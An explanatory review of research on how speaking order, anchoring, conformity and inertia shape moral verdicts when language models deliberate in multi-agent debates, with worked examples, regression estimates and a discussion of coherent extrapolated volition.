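# Speaking order, anchoring and conformity when language models deliberate about moral questions

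## How language models are made to deliberate, and what makes a group verdict arbitrary

A large language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. It keeps nothing from one request (a call) to the next, so the prompt must contain everything that should influence the answer. Multi-agent deliberation, which researchers more often call multi-agent debate, builds a discussion out of such calls. A controlling program sends one question to several models, or to several copies of one model, then repeats the question in new prompts that include their answers. The accumulated answers form a transcript, and a pass in which every model answers once is a round. The program also needs a rule for when to stop and a way to turn the final answers into one verdict. It may wait for consensus, take a vote, or take a vote only if the models don't reach consensus.

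Every answer in a discussion, including the first, depends partly on chance, because the program normally draws each next word at random from the model's probabilities. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral judgments about healthcare decisions, 19 model configurations answered each question ten times under identical conditions. For the median model, the most common answer made up 63% to 84% of replies, depending on the question.

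*ARLArena* (2026), a paper mainly about training models for multi-step tasks, gives a compact formal version of the loop. Each of $N$ agents, which are models or copies of a model with their own prompts, first answers the task $x$ alone: $c_i^{(0)} = \mathcal{A}_i(x)$. If more than half of the answers agree, the program returns that answer without discussion. Otherwise the agents answer again, each with a prompt containing the task, the distinct answers from the previous round and the reasoning behind them, and the program checks again for a majority. $N$ is odd to prevent ties, but three agents with three different answers still have no majority. If there is no majority after the maximum number of rounds, the program picks the final answer at random from the remaining candidates, which makes the verdict arbitrary even if the discussion before it looks well reasoned.

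The interaction protocol is the set of rules that determine who answers when, what each prompt contains and when the discussion stops. Small differences between protocols can matter a lot.

### One dilemma under two protocols

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had commercial models assign blame in a thousand dilemmas from Reddit under two protocols. In synchronous debates, all the models answered at once, and each received the others' answers only when the next round began. In round-robin debates, they answered one after another, and each prompt included the answers already given in that round. A debate ended when all the models gave the same verdict, or after four rounds. Sachdeva and van Nuenen instructed the models to make finding the correct verdict their first priority and to change their verdicts if necessary, but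 not merely for the sake of consensus.

In an invented case, Mara promises to water her flatmate's plants for two weeks. On the third day her mother falls ill, Mara leaves town without telling her flatmate, and half the plants die. The flatmate wants her to pay for them. Is Mara at fault, or is nobody?

Three models, A, B and C, discuss it. Their initial stances are the verdicts they give when asked alone: A blames Mara, and B and C blame nobody. Suppose, as a simplification, that each model adopts the majority verdict among the other models' answers in its prompt, and keeps its own if those answers are split or missing.

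| Protocol and round | Model | Answers in the prompt, besides the dilemma | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, round 1 | A | none | Mara |
| | B | none | nobody |
| | C | none | nobody |
| Synchronous, round 2 | A | its own (Mara), B (nobody), C (nobody) | nobody |
| | B | its own (nobody), A (Mara), C (nobody) | nobody |
| | C | its own (nobody), A (Mara), B (nobody) | nobody |
| Round-robin, round 1 | A | none | Mara |
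| | B | A (Mara) | Mara |
| | C | A (Mara), B (Mara) | Mara |

The synchronous debate ends in its second round with nobody at fault. The round-robin debate ends in its first round, with all three models agreeing that Mara is at fault. Its transcript doesn't show that two of them would have given the opposite verdict if asked alone. If B speaks first instead of A, the round-robin debate also clears Mara.

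The habit in this example is an extreme form of conformity, a model's tendency to adopt a verdict because other models have given it. Inertia, a model's tendency to repeat its own verdict from the previous round, works against conformity. In a synchronous debate, every model gives its first verdict before reading any other model's, so inertia can act from the second round on. In the first round of a round-robin debate, only the opening speaker answers without reading another model's verdict, and the later speakers have no earlier verdict of their own to repeat. This leaves room for anchoring, the pull of an early answer on later ones, and for a first-speaker effect, the extra influence a model has on the final verdict simply because it speaks first. The example doesn't show how strong either effect is in real models, which has to be measured.

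### From arithmetic to moral questions

Researchers first used debate among copies of a model to improve accuracy on factual and mathematical questions. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of a ChatGPT-based model answer a problem separately, then showed each copy the others' solutions and asked it to update its answer. They mostly used three copies and two rounds. On arithmetic expressions with six two-digit numbers, a single copy was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote among separate answers 69.0%, and debate 81.8%. On school mathematics problems the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, though the error margins of voting and debate overlap. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, debate scored 71.1% and a single answer 63.9%. In some cases debate led to the right answer even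 though every copy's first answer was wrong, which a vote among those first answers could not have done.

These scores come from 2023 models and are now of historical interest, but Du and colleagues' observation that the models were "agreeable" is still relevant. They suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. Prompts that made a model keep to its own solution more firmly led to longer debates and better final answers, so even in arithmetic, quick agreement was not a sign of a good answer.

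People applied the method to moral questions partly by analogy with institutions that already work this way. *Simulating Ethics* (2025) models its system, ADEPT, on clinical ethics committees. ADEPT runs structured debates between model personas that represent ethical theories or institutional viewpoints, and it logs every speech and every justification of a vote so that someone can audit them. Another reason was the way models were being used in practice. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) describes moral decisions being handed to groups of models, and its examples include doctor and patient agents in simulated clinics and groups that divide up legal work.

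Du and colleagues could count right answers, so they could tell whether a debate had helped or had merely ended. Moral verdicts don't allow this. As van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) point out in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, correctness has no agreed definition for such verdicts, so nobody can dismiss a changed answer as an error around a known truth. The remaining measures are weaker, and the most tempting is agreement.

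How often models agree depends heavily on the rules of the debate. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three agents representing different stakeholders discussed moral dilemmas under several protocols. With a fixed menu of actions and three rounds of plain debate, only 6% of the debates reached full consensus. Another protocol showed the agents a synthesis of their positions. No agent rejected it outright, but each asked for a different change, so no debate reached full consensus. When the program merged those changes into one proposal and forced each agent to accept or reject it, 78 of 82 debates (95.1%) ended in full consensus. Some of that may be real progress, since the merged proposal met almost every request for a change. But since changing the procedure can move the rate from 6% to 95%, the rate is not evidence that the verdict is right or that the same group would reach it again.

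### Shift, order and chance

A discussion can do three different things to a verdict, and only two of them make it arbitrary.

Deliberation can shift verdicts systematically, meaning in the same direction every time. For example, *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* reports that groups of models lean further than single models towards judging an act by its total consequences. Whether such a shift is an improvement or a distortion, an observer can predict it, look for the arguments behind it and object to them.

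Deliberation can produce path dependence, where the final verdict depends on features of the discussion that give no reason for it, such as who spoke first or which answer happened to come up early. It can also produce rerun variability, where the same procedure reaches a different verdict on the same question when run again. The two overlap, since a chance early answer can sway the whole group, but a test for one can miss the other completely.

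A little algebra makes the difference plain. Write $p_\pi(v)$ for the probability that the group reaches verdict $v$ when its members speak in order $\pi$, and $\bar p(v)$ for the average of that probability over all orders. If two runs each draw their speaking order at random, the probability that they end in different verdicts is

$$1-\sum_v \bar p(v)^2 \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[1-\sum_v p_\pi(v)^2\Big] \;+\; \sum_v \mathrm{Var}_\pi\big(p_\pi(v)\big).$$

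The expectation on the right is the disagreement between reruns when the speaking order stays fixed, and the variance term is the disagreement added by varying the order. Neither term includes systematic shift, which is the distance between $\bar p$ and the verdicts the models give without discussion.

In Mara's case, the three models can speak in six orders, and A opens in two of them. The outcome never varies within a fixed order, so a hundred reruns in the order A, B, C would all give the same verdict. If the order is random, Mara is blamed in a third of the runs, and two runs contradict each other with probability 4/9. All of the arbitrariness is in the variance term, so rerunning the debate in one order cannot reveal it.

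To test whether deliberation reduces arbitrariness, a discussion should be compared with an independent baseline, in which the same models answer the same wording of the question separately and someone counts their verdicts. Comparing it only with a single model credits discussion with a gain that comes from having several answers. If a model gives the less usual of two verdicts in 20% of its runs, a majority vote among three separate copies produces that verdict in $3(0.2)^2(0.8)+(0.2)^3$, or about 10%, of cases. A discussion that produced it in 15% of cases would be more stable than the single model but less stable than the vote. Du and colleagues included such a vote in their mathematics tests, and later researchers have emphasized this comparison most. In Mara's case, the count is two to one for "nobody" every time, so the round-robin debate with a shuffled order has introduced instability.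 Counting averages out random variation, but it does not correct a leaning that all the copies share.

Models' verdicts may contain little randomness for discussion to remove. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that when asked about the same everyday dilemma three times, GPT-4.1 gave identical verdicts for 96.1% of dilemmas and DeepSeek V3 for 86.6%. In the same study, however, retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, and differently structured versions of the instructions led to the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. Newer models show a related weakness. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten frontier models in 23 configurations on moral dilemmas, and in every configuration the verdicts shifted with some feature of the answer format, such as the word "yes" or which option came first.

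On these figures, most of the instability of single models comes from the wording and form of the question. Models that discuss a dilemma all read the same wording, so discussion probably won't cancel its influence unless the wording pushes different models in different directions.

### Ideal reflection and the problem of spread

Whether discussion settles on one answer matters to an older and more ambitious idea, that AI should serve what people would agree on after ideal reflection rather than what they want today. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed this as the first goal for a superintelligent system. The system would work out what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act on those wishes where they agree strongly. A majority would not always prevail, since a muddled preference of 60%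 of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%.

Coherent extrapolated volition includes discussion by definition, because one of its conditions is that people "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky explains that the system should not extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell. It has to model how people would influence one another, which makes the order of their conversations relevant.

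He saw that the result might not be unique, and used "spread" for cases in which a person's extrapolated wish becomes unpredictable, intractable or random. More reflection does not reliably reduce spread, since on his account extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person can either reduce or amplify it. As spread grows, the system has less licence to act, and its licence to bring something about shrinks faster than its licence to prevent something. Where humanity's course is still open, the system should leave options open. When the combined unpredictability and self-contradiction grow too great, a young system "does not guess"; it leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary of the proposal, the system acts to the extent that most people, so extrapolated,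 would "predictably" want the same things. An agreement that depends on who spoke first does not meet that condition.

The same difficulty arises for idealizing subjectivism, the general view that what is valuable for a person is whatever that person would value after some ideal process of reflection, and that it is valuable because they would value it. Someone who reads a persuasive book before a formative experience may end up with different values from someone who has the experience first, even if both finish with exactly the same information. Appealing to the true values cannot settle which order is right, because on this view the process is what makes them the true ones. Asking the idealized person which process was right does not help much either, since the answer may depend on the process that person went through.

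Defenders can reply that the paths may eventually converge. They can also reply that the endpoints may differ in detail but still have a lot in common. If every plausible endpoint condemns some act, then the act is a mistake for that person no matter which endpoint counts. The second reply seems better to me, but defenders also have to support it case by case, by looking at many paths.

Nobody can rerun a human life to check many paths, but researchers can easily run a discussion among models hundreds of times, shuffle the speakers and measure how much the verdicts vary. However, agreement among models is not the same as agreement among people.

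Spread may also be harmless. If blaming Mara and blaming nobody are equally defensible, a procedure that picks either one by chance has made no mistake, and people often settle ties by lot. Yudkowsky is relaxed about one form of the problem. If different starting designs for the system lead to several stable endpoints, each satisfactory by its own standards, his comment is "okay. Whatever", so long as people end up somewhere good to live. He jokes about rolling thirteen dice to set the program's random seeds.

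Some evidence fits this relaxed view. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed how a dilemma was told, verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. Flips were also more common on dilemmas where a model's answers already varied between identical runs. Much of the instability therefore occurs in cases that can reasonably be read in more than one way.

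Somebody sets the speaking order, often once for all cases, so it isn't random like a coin toss. If model A always speaks first, its leanings can decide every close case in the same direction, and anyone who knows this can choose the verdict by choosing the order. A lottery is also easier to accept when the people subject to it know that it is one, but a unanimous transcript suggests that the verdict didn't depend on chance. The differences between verdicts aren't always small, either. Of the flips that van Nuenen and Sachdeva recorded when a story was told differently, 58.0% changed whether the narrator was judged to be at fault, which was the question the narrator had asked.

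## A thousand everyday dilemmas debated in parallel and in turn

The models in Mara's case follow a rule invented for the example. To study real models, Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran more than 30,000 debates, about half of them among three commercial models: GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. (Below, GPT, Claude and Gemini refer to these versions, and other versions may behave differently.) The researchers presented an early account at a machine-learning workshop in 2025 as *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*. The current version adds open-source models.

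The dilemmas come from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their own lives and ask commenters who was in the wrong. Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected 3,272 posts from January to March 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. For each post they extracted the verdicts from up to 100 comments and computed their entropy, which is highest when commenters split evenly among the options. They kept the 1,000 posts with the highest entropy. The rates below therefore describe cases that divide people, where a discussion has more room to go either way than it would on ordinary moral questions.

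Each model could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. Blaming only the other party clears the poster completely, and this verdict matters most in the results. The prompts called the models Agent 1, Agent 2 and so on, so none of them could defer to a competitor's name. Every answer had to state a verdict, then explain it in at most two paragraphs. In the round-robin debates, the prompt also told each model its place in the speaking order.

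Three pairs of models debated every dilemma in parallel. The same pairs then debated in turn, in both orders, and all three models together debated in turn in all six orders. That makes fifteen set-ups and 15,000 debates.

### Answering in parallel

The first round of a synchronous debate doubles as an independent baseline for the pair.

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Agreed in rounds 2 to 4 | No consensus | Share of dilemmas on which each model changed its first verdict |
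|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

(The three outcomes for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.)

A model can only change its verdict in a debate that gets past the first round, so the rates in the last column understate the contrast. Claude and GPT disagreed at first on 33.9% of dilemmas. Claude changed its verdict in 83% of those debates and GPT in 9%. When GPT and Gemini disagreed, Gemini changed its verdict 89% of the time, while GPT did so in six of 464 debates.

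Because GPT hardly ever changed its verdict, a parallel debate with GPT that reached consensus nearly always ended in GPT's initial verdict. In the first round, GPT blamed the other party in 78.8% of dilemmas when paired with Claude and 84.9% when paired with Gemini, while Claude did so in about 55% and Gemini in about 51%. Gemini blamed the poster in roughly a third. When debating GPT, Claude most often switched from blaming both sides, or nobody, to blaming the other party, while Gemini most often switched from blaming the poster to blaming the other party. Discussion with GPT thus produced a systematic shift towards clearing the poster, predictable to anyone who knew the three models. The procedure favoured GPT's judgment because GPT rarely changed it, whether or not it was better.

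GPT's two first-round figures differ by 6.1 points, which is odd because both come from the same thousand dilemmas, before GPT had read anything from another model, and the prompt template differs only in the number it assigns to the agent. The gap is about three and a half standard errors, even if one treats the two runs as independent samples. Claude's two figures differ by 0.2 points and Gemini's by 1.0. Perhaps GPT responds differently as Agent 1 than as Agent 2, or perhaps the service behind the model changed between runs. Either way, something with no bearing on the dilemmas changed at least 60 of the thousand verdicts.

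Claude and Gemini were more evenly matched, and their debates show a weakness of the parallel format. When two models answer at once, each can adopt the other's verdict in the same round, which leaves them still disagreeing. The two models' change rates add up to 67.4%, well over the share of dilemmas on which they disagreed, so both must have changed their first verdicts in at least 17% of all dilemmas, whichever figure in the table is wrong.

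### Answering in turn

In the round-robin debates, consensus became much more common, and GPT no longer tended to stick to its own position. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when Claude went first and GPT second, but only about 40% did when the order was reversed. When Gemini went second, the figure was about 90%, whether it followed Claude or GPT.

Claude and GPT agreed on 66.1% of dilemmas when neither could see the other's answer. On roughly a quarter of all dilemmas, going second therefore led GPT to accept a verdict it would not otherwise have given. When Claude went second, the two agreed only 40% of the time, though the rate should have been about 66% if Claude had ignored GPT's answer. Reading GPT's verdict seems to have made Claude less likely to give the same one. The round-robin instructions may also have altered the models' initial stances, but that seems unlikely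 to explain the whole 26-point drop.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the protocol alone determines the verdict. When the models debated in parallel, Claude and GPT began in disagreement and ended on GPT's original verdict in at least 21% of all dilemmas (24.5% reached consensus late, and GPT changed in at most 3.1%). When they debated in turn with Claude first, GPT switched to Claude's verdict in about 23% or 24%. If initial stances stay the same from run to run, both groups must fall within the 33.9% of dilemmas on which the models disagree when asked separately, so they overlap on at least about 10% of all dilemmas. On those, the models agree on GPT's verdict in parallel and on Claude's in turn.

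In these debates, the advantage of speaking first depended on which model spoke first and which spoke second. Claude could get GPT to agree with it by speaking first, but GPT could not do the same to Claude.

Speaking order also mattered in three-model debates. Nearly all of them reached consensus, and when Claude opened, nearly 90% ended in the first round, regardless of the order in which GPT and Gemini followed. When GPT spoke first, Gemini second and Claude third, the group blamed the other party in over 70% of dilemmas. That tilt disappeared when Claude and Gemini swapped places. A likely explanation is that Gemini, speaking second, saw only GPT's verdict and adopted it, so Claude faced two models that agreed. When Claude spoke second, Gemini often saw two conflicting verdicts and had no single one to follow. GPT also changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude.

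One of the debates that Sachdeva and van Nuenen reproduce in full concerns a man whose girlfriend will stay with him only if they take a trip to Disneyland in Florida. He doesn't want to go and would rather save the money for a house. Gemini spoke first and blamed the girlfriend. Claude then blamed nobody, and so did GPT, which opened its explanation by agreeing with Agent 2 (Claude). Gemini kept its verdict in the second round. In the third it changed to "both at fault", arguing that the man should have looked harder for a compromise. This was an odd step towards clearing everyone, since no model had blamed the man before. In the fourth round Gemini blamed nobody, so the debate ended with all three models rejecting the first speaker's original verdict.

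### Separating inertia from conformity

Raw rates of agreement mix several things together. Two models may both blame Mara because the case against her is strong, or because both tend to blame people who break promises, or because one followed the other. To separate these, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a multinomial logistic model, a regression for choices among more than two options, to the debates. It gives each verdict $v$ a score,

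$$s_v=\theta_{mv}+\phi_{dv}+\alpha_m\,\mathbf 1[v=v_{m,r-1}]+\gamma_{\text{prev},m}\,n^{\text{prev}}_{v}+\gamma_{\text{within},m}\,n^{\text{within}}_{v},$$

and the probability that model $m$ chooses $v$ for dilemma $d$ in round $r$ is $e^{s_v}/\sum_u e^{s_u}$, where the sum runs over all five verdicts.

The term $\theta_{mv}$ is the model's general preference for a verdict, such as GPT's for blaming the other party. The term $\phi_{dv}$ measures how strongly the dilemma itself favors a verdict, whichever model is judging. Including it keeps agreement on easy dilemmas from being counted as conformity. The equation adds $\alpha_m$, the model's inertia, only to the verdict the model gave in the previous round. The last two terms measure conformity. In them, $n^{\text{prev}}_v$ counts how often a verdict occurred in previous rounds, $n^{\text{within}}_v$ counts how often earlier speakers have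 given it in the current round, and each $\gamma$ is the weight the model puts on one such occurrence. In a synchronous debate nobody has spoken earlier in the round, so $n^{\text{within}}_v$ is always zero.

Raising $e$ to the power of an estimate gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of choosing a verdict are multiplied. The table lists each estimate, its 95% confidence interval and its odds ratio.

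| Model | Inertia, $\alpha$ | Conformity to previous rounds, $\gamma_{\text{prev}}$ | Conformity within the round, $\gamma_{\text{within}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.11 [2.01, 2.21]; 8.27 | 0.26 [0.19, 0.32]; 1.29 | 2.16 [2.08, 2.25]; 8.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.50 [1.44, 1.55]; 4.49 | 0.38 [0.34, 0.42]; 1.47 | 0.05 [0.02, 0.09]; 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.04 [0.97, 1.11]; 2.83 | 0.01 [−0.02, 0.05]; 1.01 | 1.65 [1.57, 1.74]; 5.21 |

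GPT has both the highest inertia of the three and the highest conformity within the round. Mara's case shows how both can be true. Suppose only two verdicts are possible, and a model on its own would blame Mara 20% of the time and nobody 80% of the time. The odds of blaming her are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25.

If one earlier speaker in the same round blames Mara, GPT's odds of blaming her become $0.25\times 8.68=2.17$, a probability of $2.17/3.17$, or 68%. The same calculation gives 57% for Gemini and 21% for Claude, whose probability is almost unchanged. If two earlier speakers blame her, GPT joins them 95% of the time and Claude 22%.

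When the models debate in parallel, GPT gives its first verdict before it is shown any other. Suppose its verdict is that nobody is at fault, as it usually would be, and it is then shown that the other model blames Mara. The other model's verdict multiplies the odds of GPT blaming her by 1.29, but GPT's own earlier answer divides them by 8.27. The resulting odds are about 0.04, so GPT switches roughly 4% of the time. With the same leaning and the same opposing verdict in its prompt, GPT blames Mara in 68% of cases if that verdict comes before its own first answer and in 4% if it comes afterwards.

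GPT can be the most stubborn model in parallel and the most yielding in turn because inertia only acts once a model has given a verdict. Inertia accounts for about half of the gap between 68% and 4%, measured on the equation's scale. The other half comes from the weaker pull of verdicts from previous rounds, 1.29 against 8.68. But a model only sees a previous round's verdicts after giving its own in that round, so some of this weaker pull may also be due to the model having already committed to an answer.

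The estimates hold up reasonably well when the equation changes. Giving each model its own conformity parameters, rather than one shared pair, greatly improved the fit, so the differences between the models are real. The fit improved further with interaction terms, which let the effect of other speakers depend on whether they support the model's previous verdict. These terms were all positive, meaning that a model is more likely to keep its verdict when others agree with it. GPT's within-round conformity barely changed in that version. Allowing for unexplained differences between debates lowered it from 2.21 to 1.83, which would reduce the 68% in the example to 61%. In both of these versions, Claude's within-round conformity fell slightly below zero, to −0.20, which is consistent with the puzzling drop in agreement when Claude answers after GPT.

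A harder problem with calling $\gamma$ conformity is that the equation includes only an earlier speaker's verdict, although later speakers also read up to two paragraphs of argument for it. If GPT blames Mara after Claude because Claude made a good point about the flatmate, the estimate rises exactly as it would if GPT had merely copied Claude's verdict. An experiment that showed later speakers only the verdicts could distinguish persuasion from copying. The distinction matters less for path dependence than it seems, because the outcome still depends on speaking order if a model finds most arguments convincing before it gives its own verdict and hardly any afterwards.

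### Shared values or matching explanations

The models' consensus would be worth more if they had come to see a case in the same way than if some had just followed others. Sachdeva and van Nuenen looked for signs of such a shared view in the values that the models' explanations mention. They reduced a taxonomy of more than 3,000 values, which Anthropic researchers had drawn from real conversations with Claude, to 48 values that suit everyday dilemmas, including personal autonomy, honest communication and child welfare. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each explanation with up to five of these values.

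GPT referred more to personal boundaries, autonomy and honesty. Claude wrote more about constructive dialogue and reconciliation, and Gemini also leaned towards empathetic communication. To compare two explanations, Sachdeva and van Nuenen divided the number of values that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one. Two explanations with five values each score 3/7, or 0.43, if they share three values and 2/8, or 0.25, if they share two.

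| Pair | Rounds with the same verdict | Rounds with different verdicts | Debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, first round → last | Debates that never reached consensus, first round → last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 0.484 | 0.324 | 0.345 → 0.453 | 0.286 → 0.304 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.443 | 0.299 | 0.268 → 0.431 | 0.269 → 0.305 |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.420 | 0.274 | 0.274 → 0.418 | 0.229 → 0.270 |

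The labels are noisy. When the judge model labelled the same explanations a second time, its two sets of labels scored only 0.638 against each other, so even perfect agreement on values would score below 1. Still, overlap rises by 30% to 60% in debates that reach consensus after disagreeing, and much less in the others. Other judge models reproduced this pattern.

One interpretation is that the models persuaded each other with their arguments. Models that changed their verdicts often adopted values that their opponent had cited and they had not. Claude and Gemini adopted GPT's language of personal liberty. GPT rarely changed its verdict, but when it did, it most often adopted empathy and understanding. For two of the three pairs, debates that later reached consensus also had more overlap in values before either model had read the other's response. This may be because shared values make agreement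 easier, or because those debates started from verdicts that were closer together.

The case for justification after the fact is stronger. The required format put the verdict before the explanation, and none of these models does any hidden reasoning before it answers, so each model wrote its explanation to fit a verdict it had already given. After a change of mind, the overlap in cited values reaches 0.453, 0.431 and 0.418, close to the 0.484, 0.443 and 0.420 that the same pairs show whenever they give the same verdict, including when they agreed without reading each other. Two models that blame the same person cite similar values however they reached that verdict, so convergence of values is little evidence of anything beyond convergence of verdicts. Gemini gave a small example of after-the-fact justification in its last turn of the Disneyland debate, when it said it was "reverting" to the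 view that nobody was at fault, a view it had never held in that debate.

The format doesn't rule out persuasion, because a model reads its opponent's reasons before it writes its new verdict. One could test whether those reasons matter by pairing the opponent's verdict with an explanation that supports a different one and seeing which the model follows.

### Different instructions and different models

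In the synchronous debates, Sachdeva and van Nuenen varied the instruction that told models to prioritise the correct verdict. Deleting the passage about goals had no effect on how often models changed their verdicts. An "adversarial" prompt, which told models to prioritise convincing their opponent, led to fewer changes of verdict and much less consensus.

With a "balanced" prompt that gave consensus the same weight as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often. GPT showed the largest increase but still changed its verdicts far less often than the other two. Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that consensus did not become more common, although their table shows a rise for two of the three pairs. The small effect on consensus is unsurprising, because in this format both models can give way at the same time and still disagree.

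When told to emphasize empathy and understanding, the models cited that value 20% to 40% more, but the debates went much the same way, including how the models dealt with disagreement. This is further reason to doubt that the values models cite drive their verdicts.

These attempts at steering were all made in parallel debate, where GPT's problem, if it is one, is that it tends to keep its initial position. The experiments don't test whether an instruction could make GPT less ready to follow an earlier speaker, which matters more to anyone who runs discussions in turn.

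The open-source models show that GPT's traits do not always occur together. DeepSeek-V3.2, which debated each of the three main models in both formats, resembled GPT in its verdicts and was slightly more stubborn, with an inertia of 2.29. But its within-round conformity was −0.698, meaning that an earlier speaker's verdict roughly halved the odds that DeepSeek would give the same one. In the example, it would blame Mara 11% of the time after another model had done so, down from 20%. GPT and DeepSeek would have seemed alike if they had debated only in parallel, but replacing one with the other in a round-robin committee would change which speaking positions matter.

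Two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 took part in synchronous debates only. The smaller, with 8 billion parameters, changed its verdict in 45% of dilemmas, more than any other model, yet failed to reach consensus in 28% to 31% of its debates, compared with 8% to 15% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Many of the smaller model's changes came in debates that never reached consensus. A model may revise its verdict often because it weighs the other side, defers to it, or has no stable view, and these causes can't be distinguished from the rate of revision alone.

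### One run per debate

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once to save money. This hardly affects the aggregate results, because with a thousand dilemmas per set-up, chance moves a percentage by two or three points and cannot produce the difference between 90% and 40%. But it makes the result for any single dilemma hard to interpret. If a group blames the poster when Claude opens and clears him when GPT opens, the order may be responsible, or the group's verdict might vary between runs in either order. Telling these apart requires repeated runs of each order on each dilemma. Researchers have since made such repeated runs with simulated policy committees. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's reruns showed that GPT-4.1's independent verdicts, at least, are fairly steady, but a group can be less steady than its members because one unusual opening answer can sway everyone who speaks after it.

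Some of the path dependence also cancels out in the totals. If changing the order turns fifty verdicts against the poster and fifty in the poster's favour, the share of each verdict stays the same even though a hundred people get a different answer. The shift in the three-model debates is therefore a lower bound on the number of dilemmas that the order decided.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen acknowledge that the models they tested are old by now. Newer models usually reason at length before they answer, which could weaken the order effect. If a model forms its own view of Mara's conduct before considering the previous speaker's answer, it has in a sense already committed itself, and inertia could then make it less likely to conform in the first round too. But the previous speaker's answer is in the prompt from the start, so the model may begin reasoning from that answer and end up defending it.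 The 2025 results don't support one guess over the other.

More recent work has begun to vary the protocol while holding the rest fixed. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) compares a format in which agents see only the current round's contributions with one in which they see all previous rounds, and compares both with a baseline of no interaction. The contrast between the two formats resembles the one between $\gamma_{\text{within}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{prev}}$, but the experiment varies it directly, so no regression is needed to recover it. In a third format, an external judge model reorders the agents during the debate and silences one of them each round. The speaking order would then have a reason behind it, though it would also partly depend on the judge's own biases. The study measures the quality of the debates. A corresponding experiment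 on moral verdicts would run current models through every speaking order several times per dilemma and compare the results with an independent baseline.

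## Trolley problems and ventilator rationing discussed in groups

In the Reddit debates, the verdict depended on whom GPT, Claude and Gemini each blamed at first and which of them yielded to the others. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* removed differences between models by letting each model talk only to copies of itself. It tested GPT-4.1 and five open-source models: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ.

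The main dilemmas resemble the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one other person. In "personal" dilemmas, someone does the harm directly, for example by pushing a person to their death. In "impersonal" dilemmas, the harm is indirect, as when someone flips a switch that diverts the trolley. Accepting the harm is the utilitarian answer, because utilitarianism judges an act by its effect on total welfare.

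Working alone, a model wrote an argument about each dilemma and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies took turns for six rounds. On each turn, a copy read the discussion so far, responded and ended with a rating. The prompt made consensus the goal and invited the copies to change their minds if the arguments warranted it. Afterwards, each copy wrote a private reflection with a final rating, on the assumption that the others would never see it. This gave a copy that had only gone along with the group a chance to change its rating. But its prompt still contained the full discussion, so the reflection doesn't show what the copy would have thought without that discussion.

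### How far the ratings move

Discussion made the models more accepting of harm in personal dilemmas and caused no significant change in impersonal ones. In a regression for ordered ratings, the shift for personal dilemmas was $\beta = 0.594$, meaning that discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by 1.81. If a model working alone rated an act above the midpoint 20% of the time, the same model in a group would do so about 31% of the time. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly.

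The table applies the same calculation to the separate estimate for each model.

| Model | Shift from solo to group, $\beta$ | Factor by which the odds rise | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 57% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 36% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (significant only in groups of three) | 1.8 | 31% |

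The regression does not account for the dependence between ratings from the same discussion, so the estimates are probably less precise than they look. The overall effect on personal dilemmas is almost twelve standard errors from zero and would still differ from zero after a sizeable correction, but the effect for GPT-4.1 might not. On personal dilemmas, the models' average ratings when answering alone ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all on the disapproving side of the scale, so a group can move considerably towards approval and still disapprove.

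The researchers print in full one discussion about a parent in an occupied country. An enemy doctor will kill one of the parent's two children in an experiment if the parent hands that child over, and both if the parent refuses. Two copies of a model discussed how acceptable it is to choose a child. Their successive ratings were 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and their private ratings were 7 and 6. Early on, the copies gave arguments, such as that the parent had no free choice. Later they mostly repeated themselves, sometimes in whole paragraphs. The ratings rose from 5 to 6 when one copy wondered whether their scores underestimated the complexity of the situation, although complexity gives little reason to find the act more acceptable.

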